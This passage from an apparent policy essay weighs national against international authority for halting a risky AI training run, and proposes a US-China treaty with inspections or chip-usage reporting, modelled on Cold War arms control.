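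At the UN, the US government opposed creating any new international authority. Defenders of this position can argue, without believing that AI is safe, that an international council would be slow, open to political pressure and unaccountable to voters, and that a mistaken order could give the lead to a country that had hidden its own training run. National authorities also have the police, inspectors and legal power over developers, so they could stop a run on day 31 without waiting for anyone abroad.

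This argument is persuasive about who should switch off the chips, but less persuasive about whether they would. An American government that can stop its own developer still has no assurance that China will stop too, so *B* stays high on both sides. The Cold War suggests a way to provide that assurance without a new institution. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles by treaty and checked compliance mainly with their own satellites, and later with their own inspectors. The United States and China could sign a similar treaty that requires both to halt training after a joint finding by their national testing institutes. But satellites that can count missile silos cannot see what a data centre is training, so each government would have to let in the other's inspectors or trust equipment that reports how the chips are being used.
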